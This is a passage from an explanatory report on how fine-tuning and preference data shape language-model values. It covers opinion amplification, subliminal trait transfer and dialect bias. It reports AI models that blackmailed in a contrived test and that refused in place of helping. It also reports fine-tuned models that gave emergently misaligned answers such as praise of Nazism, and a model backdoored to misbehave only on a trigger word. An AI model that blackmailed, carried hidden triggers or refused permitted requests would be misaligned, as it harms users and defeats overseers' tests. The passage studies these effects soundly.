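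Bhatia and colleagues trace the neutrality of WildChat's chatbot-written answers to GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides. In a sample of 500 neutral examples, 62% were refusals or near-refusals, and only 38% gave a balanced discussion. A stance score classes both as neutral, although a user who asks about immigration gets far more help from the main arguments on each side than from a statement that the chatbot has no opinions. Much of the newly trained models' apparent even-handedness was probably copied refusal. Alpaca's answers came from another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the researchers link their supportive slant to a wider tendency for synthetic data to be too agreeable.

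Filtering out answers that show an unwanted behavior does not always stop a model from learning it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the trained model picked up Gemini's habits of doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Neither habit persisted when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from two other companies' models. A third habit, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on the source of the answers.

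The team then replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. This removed the confusion about the year, whereas dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the answers to 540 role-play prompts removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did little. This may be because the model generalises from Gemini's remaining answers when prompts are dropped, while replacement gives it different examples to follow. The team could not identify what in the remaining answers carried the habits.

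Training examples may sometimes pass on a preference that a reader could not find in them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the numbers, came to prefer owls too. Google DeepMind used two different Gemini models, and the team takes its results as evidence of a different mechanism.

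Copied traits don't necessarily get stronger with each generation of models. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that they rarely did when models were trained repeatedly on synthetic documents. The paper suggests that a trait could plausibly build up through repeated preference training if users keep choosing the answers that show it.

### Checking answers and pairs before training

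Before training anything, a developer can do much of what Bhatia and colleagues did. The developer can write a few dozen questions on which the model's stance will matter and score the stance of the base model's answers, because the model may already lean the intended way. The developer can then find the demonstrations closest in subject to those questions and score those the same way. The forum could use "keep", "remove" and "no verdict" as its stances, and should count refusals separately from balanced answers. Someone should read about a hundred of the examples to check the scoring. If most demonstrations about slang give no verdict, the chatbot will probably learn not to give one.

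Each answer's record should also name the person or model that wrote it. If testing shows that the fine-tuned model has picked up a habit from one of these models, the developer can then have someone else rewrite the relevant answers. In Google DeepMind's experiment, rewriting answers worked better than deleting them.

For preference pairs, the developer scores both answers and calculates the value gap for each topic. The gap doesn't show which side the preferred answers favour, so the developer also calculates the net difference, which is the average support in the preferred answers minus the average support in the rejected ones. If 1,000 pairs about mock abuse each have a gap of 1.27, but half prefer keeping the comment and half prefer removing it, the average gap is large but the net difference is zero, and the model learns no overall rule from them. The split may reflect a real difference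 between the comments, or the labellers may never have agreed on the rule. The developer has to read the pairs to find out which.

If nearly all the gaps are small, more pairs of the same kind are unlikely to change the model's stance. The developer can pick the few pairs with a clear contrast (as Liu and colleagues did), write new ones, or put the value into the demonstrations. A large net difference on a subject nobody meant to teach is just as important to catch, since DPO may turn it into a firm opinion.

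## Balancing viewpoints and correcting a learned preference

Suppose the music forum's staff have collected 1,000 example answers about mock abuse between friends. The moderator leaves the comment up in 700 of them and removes it in 300. A model trained on these answers may leave such comments up more than 70% of the time. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of training on political and social opinions, and their models usually favoured the larger side more strongly than the data did.

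### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

The researchers started with OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans between 2017 and 2021. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have a high-school education or less, and Evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They treated each group's most common answer as its opinion. They kept only questions where the two groups' answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

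The researchers trained the models on half of the questions in each comparison, each in 25 wordings, and held out the other half. The party training set had 2,500 examples. Between runs, the researchers changed only the share of examples that followed the first group, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

In SFT, this is the share of example answers that come from group 1. In DPO, every pair contains both groups' answers, and the share determines how often group 1's answer is preferred. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers to a question and a program rewards those that match one group's answer. The program picks that group at random each time, and the share is the probability that it picks group 1.

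Three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) went through five training sequences. One was SFT alone, and the others followed SFT with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so the imbalance was introduced only in the final stage.

### Measuring agreement and amplification

The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model sides with group 1, counting only those on which it sides with either group:

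agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches group 1's and group 2's. Amplification is the distance by which agreement overshoots p, the share of training examples that follow group 1:

amplification = agreement − p (if p is above 0.5), or p − agreement (if p is below 0.5)

Suppose 70% of the examples follow group 1, and the trained model sides with group 1 on 90 of 100 questions and with group 2 on the other 10. Agreement with group 1 is 0.9, so amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Amplification can't exceed 0.3 with this mixture, because agreement can't exceed 1.

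The table averages the amplification scores over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight unequal mixtures from 10% to 90%. On this average, a model that always sided with the larger group would score 25 points.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
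| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, all five sequences amplified the imbalance, in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and sequence. The exception was Qwen on education, with GRPO before DPO. On uncovered questions, the models still moved towards the larger group, mostly as its share rose from 30% to 70%, but they moved less than the data did, so their scores were negative.

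Amplification also persisted when the researchers added five times as many general exam questions to the SFT data, started from instruction-tuned models, or updated all the weights of a smaller Qwen model instead of using a low-rank adapter.

### Why a 70:30 mixture produces a one-sided model

Part of the effect arises because the researchers recorded whichever option the model gave the highest probability. A model that had learned the 70:30 split perfectly would give group 1's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, so it would pick that answer every time and score 1. SFT trains a model towards this kind of split.

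Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. This check is weaker than it looks, because the second score compares the model with how answers are split within each group, and the two groups have similar splits on many of the party questions. For example, suppose group 1 splits 55:45 on a two-option question and group 2 splits 45:55. If the training data is split 70:30, a model that reproduces it exactly is more extreme than group 1 and gets the maximum score of 1.

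DPO's formula gives it a stronger tendency to exaggerate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70:30 split corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. DPO's scores are changes in log-probability multiplied by β, which the researchers set to 0.1, so a gap of 0.85 requires the log-odds of group 1's answer over group 2's to rise by about 8.5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 4,800. Training may stop well short of this point, but a 70:30 majority still pulls the model towards near-certainty.

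The order of DPO and GRPO also mattered. Liu and colleagues suggest that if DPO has already made the model confident, most of the answers it writes during GRPO will agree, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. A model that picks one option 95% of the time gives eight identical answers in about two cases out of three. DPO learns from fixed pairs, so it still has its full effect when it comes last. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, for example by making the samples more varied, but their measurements of confidence fit it.

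Amplification mostly went away when the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. They still learned the preference, but agreement rose roughly in line with the mixture. The training had also changed, because the SFT and DPO examples now included reasoning that GPT-5.4 had written to support each group's answer. We therefore can't conclude that telling an already trained model to think first would have the same benefit.

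### Opinions or option numbers

The researchers also showed the trained models the same questions with the options in reverse order, so that option 1 might now read "disagree" instead of "agree". In most cases this reversed the result, and models that had seen more Democratic answers in training now sided more with Republicans. The models had apparently learned which number to choose for a question more than which opinion to hold. The training data always listed the options in the same order, so each number always stood for the same opinion on a given question.

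This could also explain some of the spread to uncovered questions. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the Evangelical answer had the higher option number. A model that had only learned to prefer higher option numbers would appear somewhat more Evangelical on questions it wasn't trained on.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about training than about values. Whether a model learned a number or an opinion, a modest majority in the data became a larger majority in the answers, and there is little reason to think that using full sentences would prevent this. But the scores don't measure how the same model would talk about immigration in a conversation, where it could explain both positions, question the premise or say nothing about its own view. The open-ended questions in *Value Drifts* come closer to measuring that. Developers who use multiple-choice examples should shuffle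 the options during training and test the finished model in both orders.

### Correcting a preference the model already has

For the correction experiments, the researchers used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each version further on every mixture and looked for a mixture that brought agreement back to 0.5.

A second round of SFT brought every version to parity, however partisan it had been at the start. The mixture that achieved this was always between 40% and 60% Democratic. The results were the same for Qwen and OLMo.

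DPO on balanced pairs left the models close to where they began. This is consistent with the formula, which measures every change against a frozen copy of the starting model, so equal numbers of opposing pairs should produce no net change, whatever that model's opinions are. To undo a preference, most of the pairs have to favour the opposite answer. If the starting model favours one answer by 1,000 to 1, cancelling those odds takes a score gap of 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-to-one majority of opposing pairs. In the experiment, the most Republican version of Llama reached rough parity when 70% of the pairs preferred the Democratic answer, close to the two-thirds in this example.

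GRPO could fail altogether. The same Republican version stayed Republican even when the program rewarded only Democratic answers, presumably because the model almost never wrote one that could be rewarded. Combining DPO and GRPO was worse. When DPO came first, no mixture restored parity for 4 of Llama's 11 starting versions, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo's. When GRPO came first, no mixture restored parity for 3 of Llama's versions, 7 of Qwen's and none of OLMo's.

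So the sequence that amplified least was also the hardest to correct. Both results could have the same cause, since a last stage that changes a model only slightly will neither exaggerate a new imbalance nor repair an old one. Little amplification therefore doesn't mean that the model will be easy to adjust later. For the forum, the safest repair is another round of SFT on balanced answers, followed by a test. The test is needed because SFT is also among the methods that amplify most if the new data lean even slightly to one side.

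A model that firmly takes the Democratic side on half of the questions and the Republican side on the rest has an agreement score of 0.5, but someone who asks it only about gun control will get partisan answers. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 (probability spread evenly over the options) to 1 (all of it on one option). After training on balanced data, confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone but above 0.9 with SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO. These models had nearly the same agreement score but would give users very different answers.

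### What happens to the preference afterwards

Models with the same score can also differ in how easily their answers change. The researchers tried to push 297 versions of each model towards the opposing group. Some attempts changed the prompt, for instance by adding that most people choose the other answer. These worked best on models that the first round of SFT had left neutral. Models that that round had moved clearly to one side mostly kept their current answers, even if later training had moved them to the opposite side.

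Attempts that altered the weights, by contrast, more easily reversed a preference that later training had changed than one it had left alone. Further fine-tuning on only 40 opposing examples flipped 55% of Qwen's answers and 64% of OLMo's where later training had changed the original preference, compared with 20% and 26% where it had not. Anyone who fine-tunes a corrected model for a new job should therefore test its stances again, even if the new dataset is small.

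A preference can also pass to another model through distillation, a common procedure in which developers train a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama teachers that leaned towards opposite groups each answer 5,000 questions from each of three unrelated sets: pronoun puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. They then trained three small models on the answers. Students of the two teachers in a pair came to differ in the same direction as the teachers, including on opinion questions that the teachers had never seen in training.

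The effect was small. On average, the teachers' agreement scores on covered questions differed by 62.8 points, and their students' by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student. Changing only the random seed typically moved a model's agreement by 1 to 8 points in the main experiments, so a single pair of students would be weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the average difference was positive for every student, task, comparison and training sequence.

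How this happens is unsettled. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) ran the owl experiment mentioned earlier and called the effect subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found essentially none in one of three model families. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on low-rank adapters and vanishes under full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, largely agreed about full fine-tuning but attributed the effect to any restriction on how freely a student can fit its data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest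 possible adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning did pass on the trait when the dataset was far larger.

Liu and colleagues' students used adapters, so their result might not hold for full fine-tuning. It is also hard to reconcile with the original account, in which teacher and student must share a base model, because the student that picked up the most on covered questions was an OLMo model taught by Llama. Some of the transfer may have come from simple patterns in the answers. On the pronoun puzzles, the share of questions answered with "1" differed by up to 65 percentage points between the two teachers in a pair. But the preference also passed through the mathematics solutions, which have no numbered options.

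### What to balance towards

Liu and colleagues aim for equal agreement with both groups, reasoning that a model that favours one group may represent the other poorly. Weighting the groups equally also needs a justification. In the religion comparison, it gives Evangelical Protestants, a minority of Americans, as much influence as everyone else combined. In the party comparison, it gives no weight to people who lean towards neither party.

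An alternative is to match the population, so that an opinion held by 30% of people appears in 30% of answers. Wu and Bodhwani call this distributional pluralism. It suits a model that has to predict survey results. It is a strange target for a chatbot, because each user normally sees only one answer. Three users in ten would get the minority view and the rest would get the majority view, but none would learn that people disagree. The target is also hard to reach by matching the training data to the population, because a model trained with DPO on pairs split 70:30 can give the majority view almost every time.

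A chatbot can instead set out several views in one answer, which Wu and Bodhwani call Overton pluralism. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how people receive such answers. They define a neutral reply as one that earns equal approval from both sides, and as much of it as possible. They had 7,434 Americans rate replies on 20 contested issues such as abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reply written for the rater's own side scored about 0.75, and one written for the other side scored below 0.5. A reply with a short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. This format came closest to the definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues.

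Those averages are encouraging, but some cases were harder. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the reply also gave the other side's case. One participant objected to a balanced reply about school vouchers, saying "there are not two sides of this coin". A reply can also please both camps and still be wrong. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. On factual questions, giving each side a paragraph could mislead people.

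Developers already use another option, which is to have the model decline to take sides. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had instructed its Claude models to avoid unsolicited political opinions while still being able to state each position as its supporters would. Anthropic checks for equal treatment with paired prompts that make requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Answers that withhold an opinion in this way can still be useful, unlike the refusals behind much of WildChat's apparent neutrality.

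None of these options is free of values, because someone must decide which views deserve a paragraph and which questions count as contested. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept this but argue that neutrality is a matter of degree, so developers can still get closer to it. That seems right, provided developers say which version of neutrality they are aiming for, because each version needs different training data. A 50:50 mixture of one-sided answers teaches a model to argue for one side or the other, so a model meant to present both views needs demonstrations that each contain both.

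The forum needs different data for different questions. If a moderator asks whether to remove the comment "that set was filthy", the chatbot has to recommend a decision, so a balanced answer wouldn't help. Once the staff have settled the rule, all 1,000 examples should follow it, and the staff need to rewrite the 300 that don't follow it. If a member asks whether the rule itself is fair, the staff may prefer an answer that presents both sides, and they would have to write separate examples of that.

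## Testing what the data taught

The music forum's staff now have 1,000 example answers that follow one rule, but they don't know what else a model will learn from them. They need to check both the data before training and the model's answers afterwards, because some lessons are hard to see in the examples and others appear only on subjects that nobody thought to test.

### Reading preference data before training

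A preference pair records which answer won but not why. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) worked out likely reasons without listing them in advance. They turned the two answers in each pair into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few components, then broke these differences into 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", after reading the pairs in which it was strongest. A regression then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning against an answer of the same length.

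The first steps don't use the labellers' choices, so a developer can run them before paying for labels. These steps show which preferences the pairs could reveal. If both answers in every pair are secular, for example, the data can't show whether people prefer secular or religious advice.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the preferences they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
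|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Developers who mix LMArena with HH-RLHF, as many do, combine votes against refusals with votes for them. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had mostly chosen the unsafe answer. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) and barely changed its other scores.

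These are correlations, so explaining them still requires reading the pairs. Three quarters of Community Alignment's labellers place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason for the 34-point penalty. Sustainability had little to do with most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn a general aversion to the subject and apply it to prompts where it is relevant. The features also account for only about two thirds of what a fine-tuned reward model can predict about the labellers' choices.

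In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) instead started from a fixed list of seven groups of values drawn from the philosophical literature. They labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF conversations by hand and trained a classifier that was right about 80% of the time. Seeking information and gaining knowledge dominated all three datasets they audited, while justice and rights never exceeded 1.76%. In HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected answers had almost identical value profiles. Knowledge, for instance, made up 33.84% of the preferred answers' profile and 33.71% of the rejected answers'.

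This is weaker support than it seems for the view that preference pairs contain little contrast in values. Many of the labels describe the user's request more than the answer (a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as "Wisdom/Knowledge"). The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each conversation. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are the same until the final answer, so in longer conversations the classifier may never have reached the part that differed.

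Reading the data can also miss subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits described earlier. Cloud and colleagues had a harmful model write the number sequences and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it harmful.

### Olmo's values, stage by stage

In a July 2026 study, Sun, Conmy and Engels tested the model instead of the data. They followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers released the data and weights from every training stage. After pretraining, the model went through SFT on reasoning examples and then on instructions, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.

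The test had 43,960 queries, each setting two values from a list of 265 against each other without naming them. In an invented example, a parent asks for a training plan that would get a ten-year-old into a national gymnastics squad, which sets "goal orientation" against "age and developmental appropriateness". For each query, Claude 4 Opus had written 14 sample answers, one for each step from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured) on each value's scale. A judge model compared Olmo's answer with these samples and placed it on both scales. The value with the higher position counted as the winner.

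The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the matches, which gave each value a score and a rank. Because the scores are relative, a value can rise in the ranking when the foundation model favours it more or when it favours the others less.

The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during the reasoning stage and least during reinforcement learning. The base model tended to comply with harmful requests. Instruction SFT, which included examples made for safety, raised values such as age appropriateness and "trauma responsiveness". DPO then lowered the safety-related values and raised others, including luxury and sexual freedom. Safety ranked fairly low in the final model. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because all of Olmo's tasks at that stage had answers a program could check.

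### Rankings that track refusals

Many of these values moved together, and Sun and colleagues looked for a common cause. For some values, the sample answer that most favours the value is nearly always a refusal. For example, an answer may score 6 on "intellectual property rights" by declining to copy a protected work. A model that starts refusing more requests of every kind will therefore appear to give more weight to property, children and trauma at the same time.

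The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated sample answers that are refusals. They then compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of what looked like a detailed profile of a model's values could thus come from how readily it refuses.

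They then built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, and none of the sample answers were refusals. Rankings on the new test still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. The correlation may remain because the values are related, so a model that is careful about one risk is careful about others even when it answers. The second test removes the direct effect of refusing, but the 265 values are still not independent measurements.

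### Predicting the change from the data

The researchers also tried to predict how a dataset would change the ranking before training on it. They represented each training example as a direction, in three different ways:

- The gradient method calculates how training on the example would push the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
- The activation method takes a difference between two answers' activations. For DPO these are the preferred and the rejected answer. For SFT they are the example answer and the one the model would have written unprompted by the data.
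- The embedding method takes the same kind of difference from a separate text-embedding model, so it knows nothing about the model under training.

They built a direction for each value from the test's sample answers. The prediction is the average overlap between the examples and the value:

predicted shift of value v = average over all examples i of (dᵢ · v)

dᵢ is the direction for example i, v is the direction for the value, and their dot product is large when the two point the same way. A positive result alone means little, because almost any dataset may overlap somewhat with a given value direction. So they ranked the 265 predictions and compared that ranking with the ranking of the actual changes.

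Most of the correlations were positive. Embeddings did better for SFT, while activations did better for DPO and gave the most consistent results overall. The difference was clearest with a dataset of buggy code. Training on it lowered some safety-related values, which activations predicted moderately well. Embeddings represented the examples as harmless programming questions and failed to predict the change. Running the methods on 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, so the signal seems to be spread across many examples.

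Sun and colleagues nevertheless call their results somewhat inconclusive. In many cases, knowing only whether the model would refuse more or less explained the changes about as well as their methods did. The methods predicted the order of the changes but not their size, and they failed outright for some datasets.

One of these was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Its preferred answers are safer than its rejected ones, so training on it was predicted to make Olmo safer, but it made Olmo less safe. The preferred answers were still much less safe than Olmo's own answers would have been, so training on them raised the probability of answers that Olmo had already learned to avoid. A developer can catch this problem by comparing both answers in a pair with the current model's own answer, not just with each other.

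Liu and colleagues, in their work on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution described earlier, estimated that predictions of this kind could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, roughly twice what their best method reached. They also trained models on 64 different sets of six values. The more similar the activations for the values in a set, the better the model kept to those values after someone inserted a contrary answer into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't predict this reliably.

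### What the most influential example can't explain

A different approach, data attribution, starts from a particular output and scores every training example by how much it contributed to that output. Sun and colleagues used it to look for the cause when Olmo began to confirm a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. In the highest-scoring preference pair, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused, which seems consistent with the change in behaviour.

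But the lowest-scoring pair preferred a refusal, and attribution doesn't explain why such pairs failed to prevent the behaviour. Some example always has the highest score. If the forum's data contained 600 answers that keep a comment and 400 that remove it, the method could rank one "keep" answer as the most influential of its kind whether the chatbot learned to keep comments or remove them. The score is still useful for repairs, since a developer can remove the top examples and train again.

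To explain the behaviour, one has to know the net effect of the whole dataset. Olmo became safer when trained on only the safer half of WildChat than when trained on the full set, despite having fewer examples, because the other half had counteracted the change.

### How far preference training moves values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT sets a model's stances and that common preference data hardly alters them. Sun and colleagues, however, found that DPO was one of the two stages that changed Olmo most. Different data can't fully explain the difference between these findings, because both groups trained models on HH-RLHF.

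The measures probably matter more. Suppose a model refuses to discuss abortion before DPO and gives a balanced account afterwards. Bhatia and colleagues' stance scores would count both answers as neutral and show no drift. In the Olmo test, the same change could move dozens of values.

Movva and colleagues' audit fits this explanation. HH-RLHF's labellers showed a clear preference about how to handle violent or illegal requests, so the preferred and rejected responses differ in compliance. Bhatia and colleagues found very little difference in stance between the responses in the same dataset. Preference training could therefore change which requests a model complies with without changing the political stances it expresses.

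Rankings may also make a change look larger than it is. If many values have nearly equal scores, small shifts can reorder them, and a low correlation between two rankings doesn't measure how differently the model would answer a user. A stance share is easier to interpret, since a shift of 0.10 means about one answer in ten has changed.

The effect of preference data also depends on what the model has already learned. Sun and colleagues trained Olmo on a smaller set of its preference pairs, then again with every label reversed. The contrast within the pairs was identical, but the reversed set, which favoured refusals, changed the model more. Olmo had already learned to be cautious during SFT, and reinforcing that caution was easier than undoing it. Running both tests on the same models at every stage would show how much of the disagreement is about measurement, but nobody has done this yet.

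### Narrow data with broad effects

Both studies used general-purpose data for most of their training. A dataset about one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour outside that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

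The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways unrelated to code. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge model rated 20% of its answers as harmful, or misaligned. Some praised Nazi ideology or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

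In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. This suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip a flaw into someone's program without telling them.

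Later work has looked for that "kind of assistant" inside the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an ordinary model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They traced these features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The format of the training data therefore seems to matter as well as its subject.

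Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a model read identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced up to 45.4%. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something already present in the model. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and the experiment covers only a single model, with 14 billion parameters. In that model, fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material produced misaligned answers at least as often (4.5 to 8.0%) as fine-tuning on insecure code with no explanation (1.8 to 5.2%), which counts against the idea that the misalignment comes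 from the intent implied by the code.

The effect is well established. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, for example, reports that fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned responses from zero to 40.7%. The effect is also partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before the harmful training could predict its scores afterwards. Sun and colleagues found that datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice all pushed a small Llama model's values in nearly the same direction, though their method didn't predict how openly harmful the model would become.

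A forum might train a chatbot on thousands of sneering replies to rule-breakers, though it is unlikely to train one on insecure code. Nobody seems to have tested whether such replies would make the chatbot contemptuous outside moderation. Testing it only on moderation questions wouldn't reveal this.

### Weaknesses of value tests

The easiest test is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) shows that the results can depend heavily on the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. With one prompt, caring for people close to oneself ranked third among Gemini Pro's values at temperature zero and thirteenth at 0.7. With another prompt, it ranked third at both temperatures. A questionnaire also measures the values expressed in a model's answers about itself, which may differ from those reflected in its advice. In forced-choice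 tests, a model may also have learned an option's number instead of its meaning.

Free-text answers avoid some of this but need a judge to score them. Nadaf found that his judge model, which could give any alignment score from 0 to 100, used only about ten values. The number of answers below a cut-off of 30 therefore mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. The choice of questions can matter just as much. Nadaf points out that the 20% rate for GPT-4o comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen before the experiment.

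The format of a test can also hide a change. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers more often when they asked models to respond in Python strings or JSON, which resemble the code in the training data. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers in the Python format. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so passing a test doesn't prove that nothing is wrong with a model.

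### A test plan

The forum should first give the whole test to the model it intends to fine-tune, as a baseline. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that instruction training shifts values in different directions in different models, so another model's results can't serve as the baseline. If training has several stages, the staff should save and test the model after each one. Otherwise they may not notice if DPO undoes what SFT taught.

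The questions should go well beyond the training data. About a third could be moderation cases that don't appear in the examples, including some in the exact format of the training prompts. Another third could cover related subjects, such as how to settle a quarrel between members. The rest should be about health, politics, money and what the model would do with power, which have no connection with the forum. The staff should finalise the questions and the scoring rules before they see any results.

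The model should answer in its own words, with the settings that members will use. As with the training data, evaluators should count refusals separately from balanced answers and check about 100 scores by hand. Rescoring the answers with a second judge model can show whether the result depends on the first.

Each question needs several answers, but repeating questions doesn't replace adding more of them. With 50 questions and five answers to each, a share near 50% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points if all 250 answers were independent. If the model always answers a given question the same way, the test has only 50 independent observations and the standard error is about 7 points. Detecting rare behaviour requires even larger samples. If 6% of answers are harmful, a test with 20 independent answers has a 29% chance of finding none.

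The staff should also repeat the fine-tuning with at least three random seeds, since the seed alone can move a model's opinions by several points. To help separate the effect of the values from the effect of fine-tuning in general, they should train a control model on the same number of forum questions, with answers of similar length and style that give no verdict. If both models change equally on an unrelated subject, the forum's rule about mock abuse is probably not the cause.

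## Checking how a model treats dialect

The forum's test plan puts every question in standard English, but some members may write in African American English (AAE), a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. For example, a speaker can leave out "is" or "are", or use a double negative such as "ain't nobody". A model might give these members worse answers or treat their grammar as a mistake, and a test written only in standard English would miss both problems.

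### How preference pairs can rank two varieties

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies". Two replies could be identical except that one has "your sister, who keep dragging you" and the other has "keeps". A labeller who mistakes "keep" for a typing error will prefer the reply with "keeps". Training on enough such pairs makes the model less likely to use AAE grammar, even when answering people who use it.

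Few pairs can teach this preference so directly, since the researchers' dialect detectors flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in the preference data for the open model OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu 3. A model could also learn the preference from pairs that contain no dialect. If labellers consistently reward carefully edited prose, a model may score anything that looks unedited lower, and it may treat AAE as unedited if its training data contained little of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a finding that AAE makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, where automatic filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of it.

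Using language models in place of human labellers may also introduce dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that models showed more bias against AAE tweets when comparing them directly with standard-English tweets than when rating each tweet alone. This matters for preference labelling, which normally uses direct comparison.

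To measure such a preference, a tester needs pairs of texts that mean the same thing in two varieties. The tester can vary the request to see whether the model helps both users equally well, or vary the reply to see which variety training would reward. A model can pass one test and fail the other, since it may understand African American English (AAE) perfectly but never write it.

### Seventeen reward models

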